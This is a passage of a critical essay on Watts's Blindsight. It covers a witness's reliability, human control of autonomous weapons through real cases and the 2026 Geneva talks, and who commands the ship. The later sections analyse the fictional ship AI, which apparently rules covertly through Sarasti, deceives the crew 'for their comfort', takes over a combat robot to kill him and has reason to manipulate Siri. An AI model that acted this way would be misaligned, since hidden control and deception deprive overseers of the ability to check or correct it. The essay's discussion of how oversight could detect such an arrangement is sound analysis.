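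Then Sarasti drives a blade through Siri's hand. As Siri tries to pull free, the blade splits the hand to the heel of the palm, and a robot burns his back. Sarasti follows him down the corridor, explaining that Siri's consciousness of pain distracts him, so he watches one threat and misses another. He adds that the scramblers could do better. When Bates tries to stop Sarasti, he knocks her aside.

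This is a poor experiment. The scramblers were repeating familiar puzzles and knew that correct answers would stop the microwaves. Siri had no task, no warning and no way to make the pain stop. A fair comparison would need a human who had practised. It would also have to rule out the possibility that the scramblers performed steadily because they hadn't yet noticed the oxygen.

At the height of the attack, Siri briefly stops understanding speech and sees his crewmates as moving meat. A voice tells him to get out of his room, meaning the Chinese Room, and understand something for once. He says he can't tell us what the voice said, only what he heard, which was a long, fluent argument that self-awareness is slow, wasteful and perhaps parasitic. The novel's central idea therefore comes from a man in shock who may not be repeating the actual words.

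At first Siri takes Sarasti's attack for cruelty or madness. James tells him otherwise. The crew knew that Sarasti meant to prepare Siri for an unwelcome idea, but not that he would use violence. Sarasti was trying to persuade Earth through Siri, not Siri himself.

Sarasti confirms this about an hour before he expects the ship to destroy itself along with Rorschach. Siri's detachment was good enough, he says, "if your purpose is only to transmit". Now Siri has to convince people, so he has to believe. People explain away evidence that arrives a little at a time, as they have done with genocide and a warming climate. Siri is worse than most because he turns whatever he doesn't understand into mathematics. A drone could carry the data home, but it couldn't answer people's denials. Sarasti also admits that he sent Siri into Rorschach partly for this purpose, since an observer who had stayed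 outside would have seen what Sarasti was doing.

### From conduit to advocate

Siri leaves Earth as a conduit, but by the time he leaves *Theseus* his job is to be an advocate. One can judge a conduit by comparing what went in with what came out, but an advocate succeeds when the audience changes its mind, whether or not the message is true.

Sarasti's reasons for the change have some merit. A correct warning is useless if everybody ignores it, and a witness can answer questions that a recording can't. The message would also affect what Earth should do. Sascha asks Siri to imagine how human broadcasts look to an intelligence with no self. To such a listener, they are complex signals with no useful content, so they waste its resources and look like an attack. If she is right, friendlier messages would make things worse.

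The difficulty is how Siri came to believe it. A sincere witness is evidence for a claim only if he would have been less likely to believe it had it been false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes this exact:

odds after hearing him = odds before × P(he believes it, if true) ÷ P(he believes it, if false)

Suppose someone on Earth gives Sarasti's theory a one in five chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. An ordinary investigator might come to believe such a theory 90 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. If he testifies that he believes it, the odds triple to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. But suppose Sarasti's treatment would have convinced Siri 90 percent of the time whether the theory was true or false. Then Siri's testimony leaves the odds at 1 to 4, however moving it is.

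The real figure for Siri probably lies in between, because he doesn't give in at once. He spends days reading about consciousness in the ship's records and becomes certain that Sarasti is wrong, though he can't say why. He changes his mind while talking with James, when he remembers that she had asked a captive scrambler to name the objects on its screen and it had left out the picture of a scrambler. James had assumed it made a mistake because it was dying. Siri decides that it had listed what it was aware of, which didn't include its own kind.

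That is at least a reason, and Siri worked it out himself. But it rests on a single wrong answer, which the captive corrected at its next attempt. Siri also reached it after Sarasti had left him alone with the ship's library and, Siri suspects, told the others to keep away. Even if he reasoned freely, he may have done so in conditions Sarasti arranged.

Mission Control sent Siri, a synthesist, so that somebody independent could report on the specialists and their commander. But Sarasti, or whatever was directing him, chose the report's conclusion, much of its evidence and Siri as the messenger. If Siri gets home, he will give Mission Control the commander's case instead of an independent account.

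### What he can predict and what he misses

Siri is an odd choice to persuade anybody. Early in the novel, when he is a boy, he has just defended his friend Pag with a rock, which is now covered in blood. Siri says he was trying to help and doesn't understand why Pag can't see that. Pag keeps a safe distance and says he thinks the real Siri died during brain surgery.

Siri grows up to be much better at predicting people. He sees that Chelsea will leave him, probably before she sees it herself, and says nothing for fear of giving her an opening. When she leaves, he can tell that she may want him to ask her to stay, but he doesn't ask. She tells him the trouble is more that he doesn't know what his words mean than that he doesn't mean them.

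At least two years later, terrorists release an engineered disease that turns her muscles and joints to bone. She leaves him an audio message, and he knows from her voice alone that she is dying. He then searches millions of records of other people's last conversations for the right way to say goodbye. She calls again, and then a third time, when she can hardly move her jaw. He watches and doesn't answer, because he "couldn't find an algorithm that fit". Throughout, he correctly infers what is happening and what she wants, but he treats the call as a problem with a correct solution, when almost anything he said would have been better than silence.

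Siri also misreads Bates, but in a different way that directly affects his reports. Over several chapters he becomes sure that she is planning to overthrow Sarasti. He describes her doubts in detail, as if from inside her mind, and after the assault he says that a mutiny is only a matter of time. Sarasti tells him that there is no mutiny and that Bates doesn't want one. He explains that synthesists aren't allowed opinions, so when Siri feels one he assumes it belongs to somebody else, and in this case he has attributed to Bates his own wish to be rid of Sarasti.

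Sarasti tells him a vampire folk tale about this. Someone assigns a laser to find the darkness in a sealed room. Wherever the laser points, it finds light, so it concludes that there is no darkness anywhere.

When a robot kills Sarasti soon afterwards, Siri assumes that the mutiny has begun. Bates denies it, and the explanation Siri later gets from the ship's AI supports her. If his reports had been getting through, Mission Control might have worried about a loyal officer. Siri's opinions still got into the reports, but the rule against opinions kept him from marking them as his own. Readers can allow for a bias that the author admits, but these reports would have presented Siri's anger as a finding about Bates.

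### Whether to believe him

The best reason to trust Siri's final account is that someone could check some of it. *Theseus* transmits everything it can until the last microsecond, and Siri has the recordings aboard his shuttle, although he says he doesn't understand them. Anyone who recovered the shuttle could compare his story with the recordings. He also admits to the spying, the unanswered calls and his mistake about Bates. These admissions are only moderate evidence that he is honest, since a clever liar would include some.

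Siri's memory is less reliable. Chelsea, who edited brains for a living, once warned him that memories are more like impressionist paintings than photographs, and that the brain inserts details afterwards. An unexplained disclaimer appears in the middle of her last call, stating that the author has combined details from several deaths for dramatic effect. It probably comes from one of the farewells Siri is searching through, but it is not marked as a quotation and could equally apply to his own scene.

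The translator tells his story in poor conditions. The shuttle wakes him for about one hour in every ten thousand so that his cells can repair themselves. That gives him about twelve hours awake in the first fourteen years of the journey, roughly the time it takes to read the novel aloud.

Siri may also have been tampered with. He concludes that Rorschach grew a new personality in James's head, hidden among lesions and tumours, and that this personality seized the controls and steered the ship towards Rorschach. But Szpindel and Cunningham had both found small tumours at the base of Siri's own brain, too small to bother treating. On one trip inside Rorschach, he had felt alien hands drag him down a passage, and voices that "claimed to be real" told him he had imagined it. He mentions none of this when he explains what happened to James.

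In *Echopraxia*, Watts suggests that aliens may have fabricated the whole account. Readers can find support for that idea here, but not proof. James's new personality did something that nobody could explain without alien influence, but nothing Siri does aboard the ship requires that explanation. Siri still can't rule out such influence by looking inward, because Cunningham had warned the crew that Rorschach could make them act and leave them certain that they had chosen to.

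Siri himself also questions whether he is conscious. Cunningham once said that an unconscious imitator could write letters home, and might give itself away with "the occasional expository infodump". Several of Siri's chapters fit that description. On the last page Siri recalls that such creatures would be good at faking it, and says he can't tell us whether he is conscious. For anyone who has to use his report, this matters less than the tumours do. People rely on a thermometer, which isn't conscious either, because they can check it against other thermometers.

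It makes sense, then, to believe Siri most about events the ship recorded and less about what other people were thinking. Sarasti hurt Siri to make him accept a theory, and Siri is least reliable about that theory. Watts doesn't vouch for it. In his notes at the end of the book, he calls the novel a thought experiment. Most people assume that the benefits of consciousness must outweigh its drawbacks, and Watts writes that they are probably right and that he hopes they are.

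Earth may never hear the theory from Siri. His shuttle couldn't pick up the fuel it needed and is coasting home, which will take decades. He takes a letter from his father as a warning to stay away. He could radio ahead, but he isn't sure he wants anyone to know where he is, so he dictates his testimony from the living half of his brain to the artificial half.

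## The officer who commands machines faster than she is

Major Amanda Bates has to command machines that fight better than she does, while Siri only has to describe minds that work better than his own. Her grunts are armoured robots twice the size of a human torso, with saws and guns, and they can find a target and fire at it before she reacts. When Siri asks whether it would be a problem to run them without her link, Bates says they run themselves perfectly well and respond faster when she isn't cluttering the network. She describes herself as "more of a safety precaution".

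That is a candid thing for an officer to say about her own job, but she doesn't explain what she is a precaution against. The crew have different ideas, and Siri changes his mind shortly before the final battle.

### Who decides to fire

People who write about autonomous weapons usually classify them by what a person has to do before a shot. Under *approval*, with the human "in the loop", the weapon fires only after a person has agreed to that target. The crew of a remotely piloted drone approve each strike. Under a *veto*, with the human "on the loop", the weapon fires unless a person stops it in time. A warship's Phalanx gun, which shoots at incoming missiles, can fire by itself while a sailor watches. When the human is "out of the loop", somebody launches the weapon and has no further say. Israel's Harpy circles an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, and no person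 picks which radar it hits.

The grunts can work in all these ways, and Bates switches between them. Left alone, they choose their own targets. When "slaved" to her, they are supposed to fire only when she wants them to. During the chase that ends with the capture of two scramblers, she bypasses the decision-making circuits of both robots and works them like puppets. So whether a human controls the grunts depends on the setting and on whether that setting works as intended.

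### The weakest link

Isaac Szpindel, the first biologist, likes Bates but doesn't want his life to depend on her reaction time. He argues that a network responds only as fast as its slowest link, which in this one is the human. Mission Control knew nothing about Rorschach when it chose her. It expected a place where drones could do the hard work, and its officials hate not being in command, so they weakened the crew's defences for the sake of political appearances. Szpindel also disputes the idea that a human makes the robots safer. He says people who count the accidental wars a human with the final say might have prevented overlook the deliberate wars that started because a human had the final say.

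To put numbers on his claim about speed, suppose a grunt takes a hundredth of a second to recognise a target and another hundredth to fire. Bates takes a quarter of a second to approve the shot, which is about how long people need to press a button when a light comes on. The total is 0.27 seconds with her and 0.02 without her, so the robot is more than thirteen times faster on its own. A quarter of a second allows her only a reflex, and judging whether the target is an enemy takes much longer.

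A warship under missile attack shows how much longer she might get. Suppose its radar picks up a missile skimming the waves 25 kilometres away, about as far as the curve of the Earth allows. The missile flies at 800 metres a second, and the ship has to destroy it at least 5 kilometres out. The missile will reach that line in 25 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second needs 5 seconds to get there, and the radar and launcher need another 5 seconds between them. The officer in charge has whatever remains:

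20,000/800 − 5,000/1,000 − 5 = 25 − 5 − 5 = 15 seconds

If she needs 5 seconds to judge each radar track, she can deal with one missile comfortably. If eight tracks appear together, she has time to judge only three. If the system needs her approval to fire, the other five get through unopposed. If she has only a veto, the system fires at those five without anyone having looked at them, even if one is a friendly aircraft that the computer has misidentified. Changing from approval to a veto gives her no more time to think and only changes what happens to the tracks she never reaches.

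If the missiles fly at 250 metres a second, she has 70 seconds by the same calculation and can judge all eight with half a minute to spare. So with the same rank, equipment and legal authority, an officer may have real control against one kind of attack and very little against another.

Szpindel is right about response time, but speed matters less inside Rorschach than he expects. The slow grunts, which take their orders as high-frequency sound, last longest there. Faster ones that communicate by light are jumpier and even more vulnerable.

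Those trips also supply a better argument than the one he made. A human controller can be deranged as well as slow, and the robots will go on following her. Rorschach's magnetic fields disturb both Bates's brain and her robots. At one point she becomes certain that she doesn't exist. Twice she believes God is speaking to her, while the grunts under her control stagger out of position and point their weapons alarmingly close to the crew.

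### Someone who can change the aim

Bates's record suggests another reason for having her there. As a lieutenant she fought the Realists, insurgents at war with a society that is moving into virtual reality. Her side had captured a saboteur who had killed more than a hundred of its people, and four soldiers had tortured two of the prisoner's friends to death. Bates had the four disarmed and gave the prisoner a loaded gun and sixty seconds alone with them, unrecorded. She then negotiated a ceasefire with the third-largest Realist group in the hemisphere, and terrorist activity in the area fell by 46 percent. Her superiors considered her actions treason and would probably have executed her if the story hadn't leaked and made her a hero.

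This is not a model of good oversight. Bates let a prisoner kill four men without a trial, and a supervisor who is free to change the aim can change it for the worse. But she also asked whether her army had to go on fighting these people at all, and a quarter of a second made no difference to that decision. A grunt, though faster, would only have worked out how to hit its target.

Her record also shows a gap in Szpindel's point about deliberate wars. The people who start wars on purpose decide whether to fight, while Bates's link affects how the robots fight after somebody else has decided. If the crew removed her from the link, Sarasti and Mission Control would still give the orders, but they would have faster weapons and one fewer officer who could object.

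The best-known real case of a useful refusal also involved someone who had a little time. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to pass warnings to his superiors, and he had no authority to launch anything. He told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles instead of five, he didn't trust the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had fooled the sensors.

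An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had minutes to decide. He could also compare the satellites' warning with his own idea of what an American attack would look like, which didn't come from them. Both probably mattered as much as his nerve. But he later said that he had been far from certain, and people remember him because he guessed correctly. If the five missiles had been real, his country would have lost part of its warning time because of the same reasoning.

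### The shot nobody ordered

On a later trip into Rorschach, Siri is alone in a side tunnel with one grunt when his displays go dead. He sees the robot's guns pointing at him. Through heavy static, Bates tells him to keep still because something is between him and the robot. He can't see it. The creature knocks the grunt aside, Bates and Sascha arrive, and now Siri can see it scrambling over their heads. There is a crackle, and the creature drifts free, charred and smoking. Bates shuts down one of the grunts before its weapon has finished sliding back into its casing.

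Sascha begins to ask whether Bates fired, and Bates says no. Sascha points out that the robots can act on their own, and Bates replies that they can't when they're slaved. When Sascha suggests a malfunction or a surge, Bates doesn't answer. As soon as they are outside, she throws the grunt into space, and the others shoot at it until only vapour is left. That may be a sensible way to treat a weapon she no longer trusts, but it also destroys the best physical evidence of why it fired.

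Back on the ship, Robert Cunningham complains that the microwaves have cooked every cell in his specimen. Bates says there was a malfunction. He doubts that a random fault would result in such precise aim at a moving object. She says something switched on autonomous targeting by chance, and refuses to discuss it further.

Cunningham's objection is weaker than it sounds. A targeting system switched on by a stray pulse would aim as well as it always does, so the shot's accuracy doesn't show what switched it on. But Bates hasn't shown that it was chance either, because the scene would have looked the same if somebody had switched the system on deliberately. Most of the grunts lost in Rorschach died or disappeared, while this one became fully armed with an alien in front of it.

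Siri eventually concludes that Rorschach sacrificed the first scrambler to provide a decoy and made its death look like an accident. Cunningham keeps the corpse beside the two live captives. When Rorschach breaks open the laboratory, the crew see two scramblers fleeing and shoot both, but one of them was apparently the corpse. The remaining live scrambler is hiding in the wreckage, and it carries Cunningham off. Planning this would have required extraordinary foresight, since the crew had no captives when the first scrambler was shot. Siri argues that there were too many lucky coincidences, but these are easy to find in hindsight.

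The Captain, the ship's AI, may also have had a part in the shot, and Sarasti could perhaps have been responsible. When Sarasti attacks Siri, one of Bates's grunts burns Siri's back, and Bates later tells Sarasti she is satisfied that he no longer has access to the grunts. So at least one other person aboard had been able to use her robots without her permission. If she didn't know this when she blamed chance, she did so without considering these other explanations.

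Real air defences have also killed people through a mixture of computer error and weak supervision. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they approved the shot because the computer reported a missile. They had almost no way to check the classification, since their communications equipment hadn't arrived and they couldn't compare what they saw with the wider picture of the air war.

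Ten days later, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had been told only to make their launchers ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired at a missile that turned out not to exist. Bates says something close to this happened with her grunt. The people in charge thought they were still deciding, but the weapon was in a mode that no longer required them to.

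The Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. Its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even an excellent classifier needs checking in these conditions. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 warnings would be false. The board recommended giving operators more control. The Tornado's destruction suggests that they also need more information, because an operator who sees only the computer's conclusion will usually agree with it.

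### A target on the battlefield

Near the end of the novel, Rorschach cripples *Theseus* with a shot that Bates had just said it couldn't fire. While the crew waits for Rorschach to return, Siri rethinks Bates's job. An enemy would soon work out that one person was controlling the robots and would try to kill her. But killing her would only free the robots to fight faster, so her link to them doesn't help win a battle. The link makes the commanding officer the most obvious target if a battle starts, which gives her an excellent reason to look for a peaceful way out. Siri decides that Szpindel had it all wrong and that Bates's job makes sense only because the robots fight better without her.

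Roger Fisher, an American law professor, made a similar proposal in 1981. He suggested implanting the nuclear launch codes next to a volunteer's heart, so that a president would have to kill the volunteer by hand before using the weapons. Bates and Fisher's volunteer are both there to make a weapon harder to use.

The difference is that Fisher put the burden on the person making the decision. On *Theseus*, Bates argues against provoking whatever lives in Rorschach, but Sarasti overrules her, and she goes in with the robots while he stays on the ship. Sarasti doesn't face the danger, so it can't make him more cautious, and Bates, who does face it, already wanted peace.

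The robot that kills Sarasti during the last attack is one of Bates's grunts. She tells Siri that it went rogue and that she could barely get it to self-destruct, but the ship's AI later indicates that it was using the robot. This is the second time a grunt has killed without her order, and both times she has blamed a fault. If she can't tell a broken robot from one that is obeying another commander, she has little authority over it.

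She regains control of the others, and they cover Siri's escape. He begs her to come with him, reminding her that she has said the robots fight better without her. She refuses, because an officer who keeps a back door open "defeats the whole purpose". A little later he hears a distant scream. Two grunts are welding a hatch shut behind him, and they seem to be moving faster than ever, though he admits he may be imagining it. If Bates has just died, their speed would support her claim that they respond faster without her.

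### The talks in Geneva

Governments have argued for years over how much human control of such weapons the law should require. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The conference began with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

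The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block what the other 127 want. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. It collapsed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny had reported that both the United States and Russia wanted to block binding rules.

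The states settled for a weaker mandate to draft an instrument that may not be legally binding. Ziegler (2026) calls this a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, on a law professor's site. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028.

In the meantime, governments have the general laws of war, which apply to every weapon, and their own policies. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a level because the department thinks the right one depends on the weapon and the situation. The warship example supports that view, since the same officer could judge every slow missile but only a few of the fast ones. But the requirement is so vague that a government could comply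 on paper by seating an officer in front of eight radar tracks and giving her fifteen seconds to judge them.

A treaty could regulate the conditions of use instead. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the kinds of target, area and duration, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. Such limits would let officers make the most important judgements before they turn a weapon on. They would still have to make sure that the weapon stayed in the mode they had chosen and that nobody else could change that mode.

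## The commander nobody can check and the machine behind him

Major Bates can shut down a robot she no longer trusts, but neither she nor anyone else on *Theseus* has that kind of control over Jukka Sarasti, the vampire who gives her orders. The crew complain about him but obey him.

The crew have a sensible reason to obey Sarasti. Szpindel jokes that people who could second-guess vampires wouldn't need them, which implies that accepting a vampire's help means obeying him. Bates tells Siri more flatly that "Sarasti doesn't guess," and she sees little sense in questioning his orders when the crew are about a hundred IQ points short of understanding the answer. They later accept his thirty-seven-minute limit on an expedition into Rorschach, though he doesn't explain the number and nobody can work out how he arrived at it.

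When the crew obeys an order like that, they learn nothing about whoever gave it. If they leave after thirty-seven minutes and survive, they still can't tell whether forty would have killed them or an hour would have been safe, and they could find out only by disobeying.

The crew also obey because Sarasti frightens them. At the first briefing he treats the comet as a decoy, meant to draw attention from the dark planet. Sascha objects that nobody who wanted to hide would light up the sky with thousands of probes, and that nobody needs a diversion until somebody is looking for them. She says a hidden camera would have done the job. Sarasti replies that it would risk detection. When she starts to point out that people noticed the probes too, he clicks his filed teeth and she stops mid-sentence. He then explains that the builders gave up stealth for speed and had their pictures before anyone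 could react. This reasonably answers her objection about the probes but not the one about the diversion, which she doesn't raise again. Susan James takes over their shared body to ease the tension.

Michelle, another of James's personalities, asks Szpindel what genius put a vampire in charge. "Where else you going to put them, eh?" he says, and asks whether she would like to give Sarasti orders. But the mission could have carried a vampire as an adviser, with a human officer to accept or refuse his advice. Szpindel would probably reply that the officer would always accept it. Even so, an adviser has to announce a plan before anybody acts on it, whereas the crew learned of the plan only after Sarasti had fired the main engine.

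Watts does give people one way to control vampires. The sight of intersecting right angles triggers seizures in them, which is why the species died out once humans began to build. Sarasti takes drugs called antiEuclideans to prevent this, and without them a four-paned window could disable him. The scientists who revived vampires left the flaw in place, officially because removing it would also have removed the vampires' gift for seeing patterns. Szpindel repeats this explanation with a crooked grin and adds that the same scientists had no trouble fixing the missing protein that once forced vampires to eat people.

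Withholding the drugs might stop Sarasti, but it wouldn't help anyone decide when to stop him. The ship's machines handle most of the crew's medical care, and if they also dispense his drugs, the ship's AI, rather than the humans, controls the supply.

### Five reasons to trust an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from a pretender. *Experts* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, takes up a modern version of the question, in which a novice must choose between two experts who contradict each other and lacks the time or ability to become an expert first. Goldman thought facts about the speaker could help even a novice who can't judge the subject. He was disagreeing with another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had written that laypeople rely on experts blindly. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes shut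 while somebody describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the judgement of people qualified to assess expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. His novice can compare two experts, but the crew of *Theseus* has only one commander, so they must decide whether to trust him at all, and nobody of similar ability can point out his mistakes.

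Sarasti does give short arguments. As *Theseus* dodges rocks on its way to Rorschach, Bates wonders whether Rorschach is throwing them. "Normal distribution," Sarasti answers, meaning that the ship's course corrections vary as they would by chance. Anyone with the navigation data and some statistics could check that, but it doesn't quite settle Bates's question. She and Szpindel have just marvelled at how precisely Rorschach steers the debris that feeds it, and something that skilled might be able to make its attacks look random.

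Other arguments rest on evidence that only Sarasti can see. After Szpindel's death, he replays six seconds of video in which James's headlamp glows through the membrane that had trapped her. He says the light has scattered off two dark objects of similar size, one of them James, and marks two points on the picture where Siri sees nothing in particular. Cunningham, the new biologist, asks why Michelle saw nobody there. Sarasti reminds him that her senses are crossed, so she feels what other people see, and Michelle did feel something grab her leg. The reasoning is easy to follow, but the crew have to take its main premise from Sarasti, and Bates accepts it at once.

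A second expert's agreement adds support for a conclusion only if that expert might have disagreed. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so counting them adds nothing to the guru's own word. The same condition applies to the Captain, which apparently backs Sarasti's conclusions.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and Sarasti and the Captain each get such questions right nine times in ten. If they work separately and agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent. If one merely repeats the other, the odds stay at 9 to 1, or 90 percent. The crew hear from the Captain only through Sarasti, so they can't tell which figure applies.

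The human specialists can offer second opinions. Goldman describes how scientists "calibrate" a colleague by comparing his or her answers with their own on subjects they know. Bates can do this with military decisions, and she often disagrees with Sarasti. She wants to send drones ahead and hold back until the crew know whether they face friends or enemies, but he goes straight in. She could count this against his judgement, but she attributes it to those hundred IQ points, an explanation that stops any disagreement from counting against him.

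His credentials are that Mission Control chose him. "The man's in charge for a reason," Bates says. Yet the officials who appointed him were presumably no better at second-guessing vampires than Szpindel is. They could have tested his raw ability. Siri's friend Pag explains that a vampire can see a Necker cube, the wireframe box that seems to flip between two positions, both ways at once. That is good evidence of an unusual brain, but it has little bearing on whether the vampire will risk a crew's lives wisely.

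The crew know more about Sarasti's interests, and little of it is reassuring. Vampires hunted humans, and Szpindel thinks they had to lose all empathy because they could eat only creatures much like themselves. When the crew come back from Rorschach sick with radiation, Sarasti expresses sympathy and Siri hears a faint hunger in it, though he thinks nobody else does. This doesn't prove that Sarasti wants the mission to fail, but the crew can't assume he shares the interests they could take for granted in a human commander, starting with a wish to get everybody home.

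Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts could assess can later become one that anyone can check. For example, anyone can look up on the day of a predicted eclipse, even if they couldn't have calculated it themselves. The crew could check Sarasti's claim that something was hiding in a similar way when the mirrors showed them Rorschach where he had said it would be.

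The crew would need to confirm many more of the commander's calls. If they could confirm five and all five were right, an adviser who was wrong 45 percent of the time would still match that record about once in twenty tries (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). To rule out an error rate of even 5 percent with the same confidence, they would need 59 correct calls in a row. The calls would also have to be of the right kind, because spotting a hidden object is a question of fact, while sending people into a lethal tunnel depends on how much their lives matter compared with what they might find.

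So the crew have fair evidence that Sarasti is clever, but little about what he wants. All of that evidence also assumes that he makes the decisions. In Goldman's parked car, the listener might open his eyes and find that the speaker has perfect vision but is repeating what he hears through an earpiece.

### Signs of a second commander

Siri has several reasons to suspect that Sarasti isn't deciding alone, and he notices most of them without adding them up.

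The earliest dates from before he woke. *Theseus* had travelled about fifteen times the Earth–Sun distance when it abandoned the comet and turned towards the dark planet. This was the biggest decision of the mission, and the ship may have made it alone, since the humans were in hibernation and Sarasti presumably was too. Mission Control could also have ordered the change, because astronomers on Earth had found the planet by then. A radio signal takes about two hours to travel that far, so Mission Control could have heard back the same day. The delay of seven months each way came later, when the ship was farther out.

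The locked communication logs might show whether such an order ever arrived. Each of Siri's three suspects had a motive for locking them, though Mission Control might simply have wanted to keep its plans secret.

More decisions came shortly before the crew awoke. Something near the planet touched *Theseus* with a laser about three-quarters of an hour earlier. The ship sent back an identical signal and then launched a probe. "We respond," Sarasti says at the briefing, without explaining who "we" are. Szpindel is indignant that Sarasti waited so long to tell the crew. Sarasti had left his pod before the others, so he could have given these orders himself.

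The crew know that Sarasti is the only one who speaks to the Captain, and they joke about it. When they wake and find his pod empty, Bates guesses that he is "communing" with it. James points out that he could do that where they are, and Szpindel replies that some things you do by yourself. As the only intermediary, Sarasti could distort messages in either direction. He could be inventing orders and attributing them to the ship, or the ship could be coming up with the orders and leaving him to deliver them.

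During the approach, Siri mentions that Sarasti is in his tent, "hardlined into the Captain", while he speaks to the others over the ship's network. A cable would carry far more than speech could, and in both directions, and nobody outside the tent could see which of the two was leading.

When Sarasti explains the strange movements of the debris, Siri refers in passing to "the conjoined intelligence he shared with the Captain", as though everyone knew about it. The phrase suggests that the two sometimes think as one, rather than one merely consulting the other.

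Sarasti's lack of a frozen replacement is another clue. People who plan a mission that carefully usually include a backup commander, unless they believe the ship already has one. But Mission Control may instead have thought one waking vampire was enough of a risk and not wanted a second on board, even a frozen one that couldn't fight. Vampires are solitary and territorial, and two of the same sex are likely to kill each other.

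Michelle unintentionally gives another hint when she complains that Sarasti talks as if he had a fifty-word vocabulary, which she calls "artificial". Szpindel, a biologist, answers that some killer whales keep quiet because they hunt seals and other clever prey that can hear them coming, and that a vampire would have the same instinct around people. His explanation is good enough that neither of them asks whether something else might be choosing Sarasti's words.

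### What the ship tells Siri

During Rorschach's last attack, one of Bates's robots kills Sarasti. The ship then uses his dead body to send Siri short, misspelled messages. Siri asks whether Sarasti ever decided anything for himself, or whether the crew had been following the ship all along. The ship replies that people dislike orders from machines and are happier this way.

Although the reply isn't a yes, it suggests that the Captain had been in charge for some time, because it gives a reason for an arrangement that already exists. It also contradicts Siri's claim at the start that *Theseus* carried no unnecessary crew because the ship "wasted no mass on self-esteem". If the reply is true, the ship carried a commander, his life support and his drugs for years, largely to spare the crew's feelings.

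Siri can't check the reply. The ship needs him to board the shuttle and carry its message home, so it has a reason to tell him whatever will make him go. It has already deceived the crew for their own comfort, and it may do so again.

Readers can understand the arrangement in at least three ways. On the *secret command* reading, the Captain was in charge from the beginning and Sarasti was its mouthpiece. This reading best fits the missing replacement and the ship's reply, but it leaves Sarasti with little to do. A human mouthpiece would have frightened the crew less and wouldn't have needed drugs to tolerate the sight of right angles. One answer is that a human would have had to explain the orders. The crew expect not to understand a vampire, so Sarasti could pass on the Captain's decisions without explanation and nobody would find that strange.

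The *joint command* reading takes Siri's phrase about a conjoined intelligence literally. A vampire sees patterns that humans miss, the ship can track a million rocks, and together they may have reached conclusions that neither could have reached alone. Asking which of them decided would then be like asking which of James's personalities decoded Rorschach's signal. The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles discusses *Blindsight* in *Unthought* (2017), mainly for its ideas about the disadvantages of consciousness, but the book's term "cognitive assemblage" is also useful here. Hayles uses it for people and machines that pass information among themselves and act on it, such as those in a Los Angeles traffic-control centre. Thinking about *Theseus* this way discourages looking for a single mastermind, but an overseer still has to find out which parts of the assemblage could have stopped a decision.

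On the *late takeover* reading, Sarasti was in command until the ship seized his body in an emergency. In its favor, he has appetites and habits that a terminal wouldn't need, and nobody sees the ship move his body until he is dead. But a machine could leave a vampire his hunger and his habit of hiding while choosing the orders he gave. This reading also fits the ship's reply least well, because the reply would have to describe an arrangement only minutes old.

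| Reading | Who decides | If Sarasti had refused | What an overseer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret command | The Captain, throughout | The Captain would have overridden or replaced him | Direct access to the Captain |
| Joint command | Sarasti and the Captain together | The plan would have changed or stalled | Separate records of what each proposed |
| Late takeover | Sarasti, until the last attack | He would have prevailed until then | A barrier between the ship's AI and the crew's bodies and weapons |

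Secret command is probably the best reading, but only because of what the ship says at the end. Before that, the crew could have studied every order without learning which reading was true, because Sarasti would have given the orders under every reading. To tell the readings apart, they needed to see Sarasti and the Captain disagree. They might have put the same question to each separately, or insisted on a second intermediary and compared the accounts. Nobody tries either, and the crew, who don't vote on the plan, might not have had the authority to.

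### A deputy and a figurehead

Officially, Sarasti is Mission Control's deputy. A deputy acts for someone else within limits, and the people who deal with him know whom he represents. They can complain to his superior, who can overrule or dismiss him. A deputy can also refuse an order, and his refusal affects what happens.

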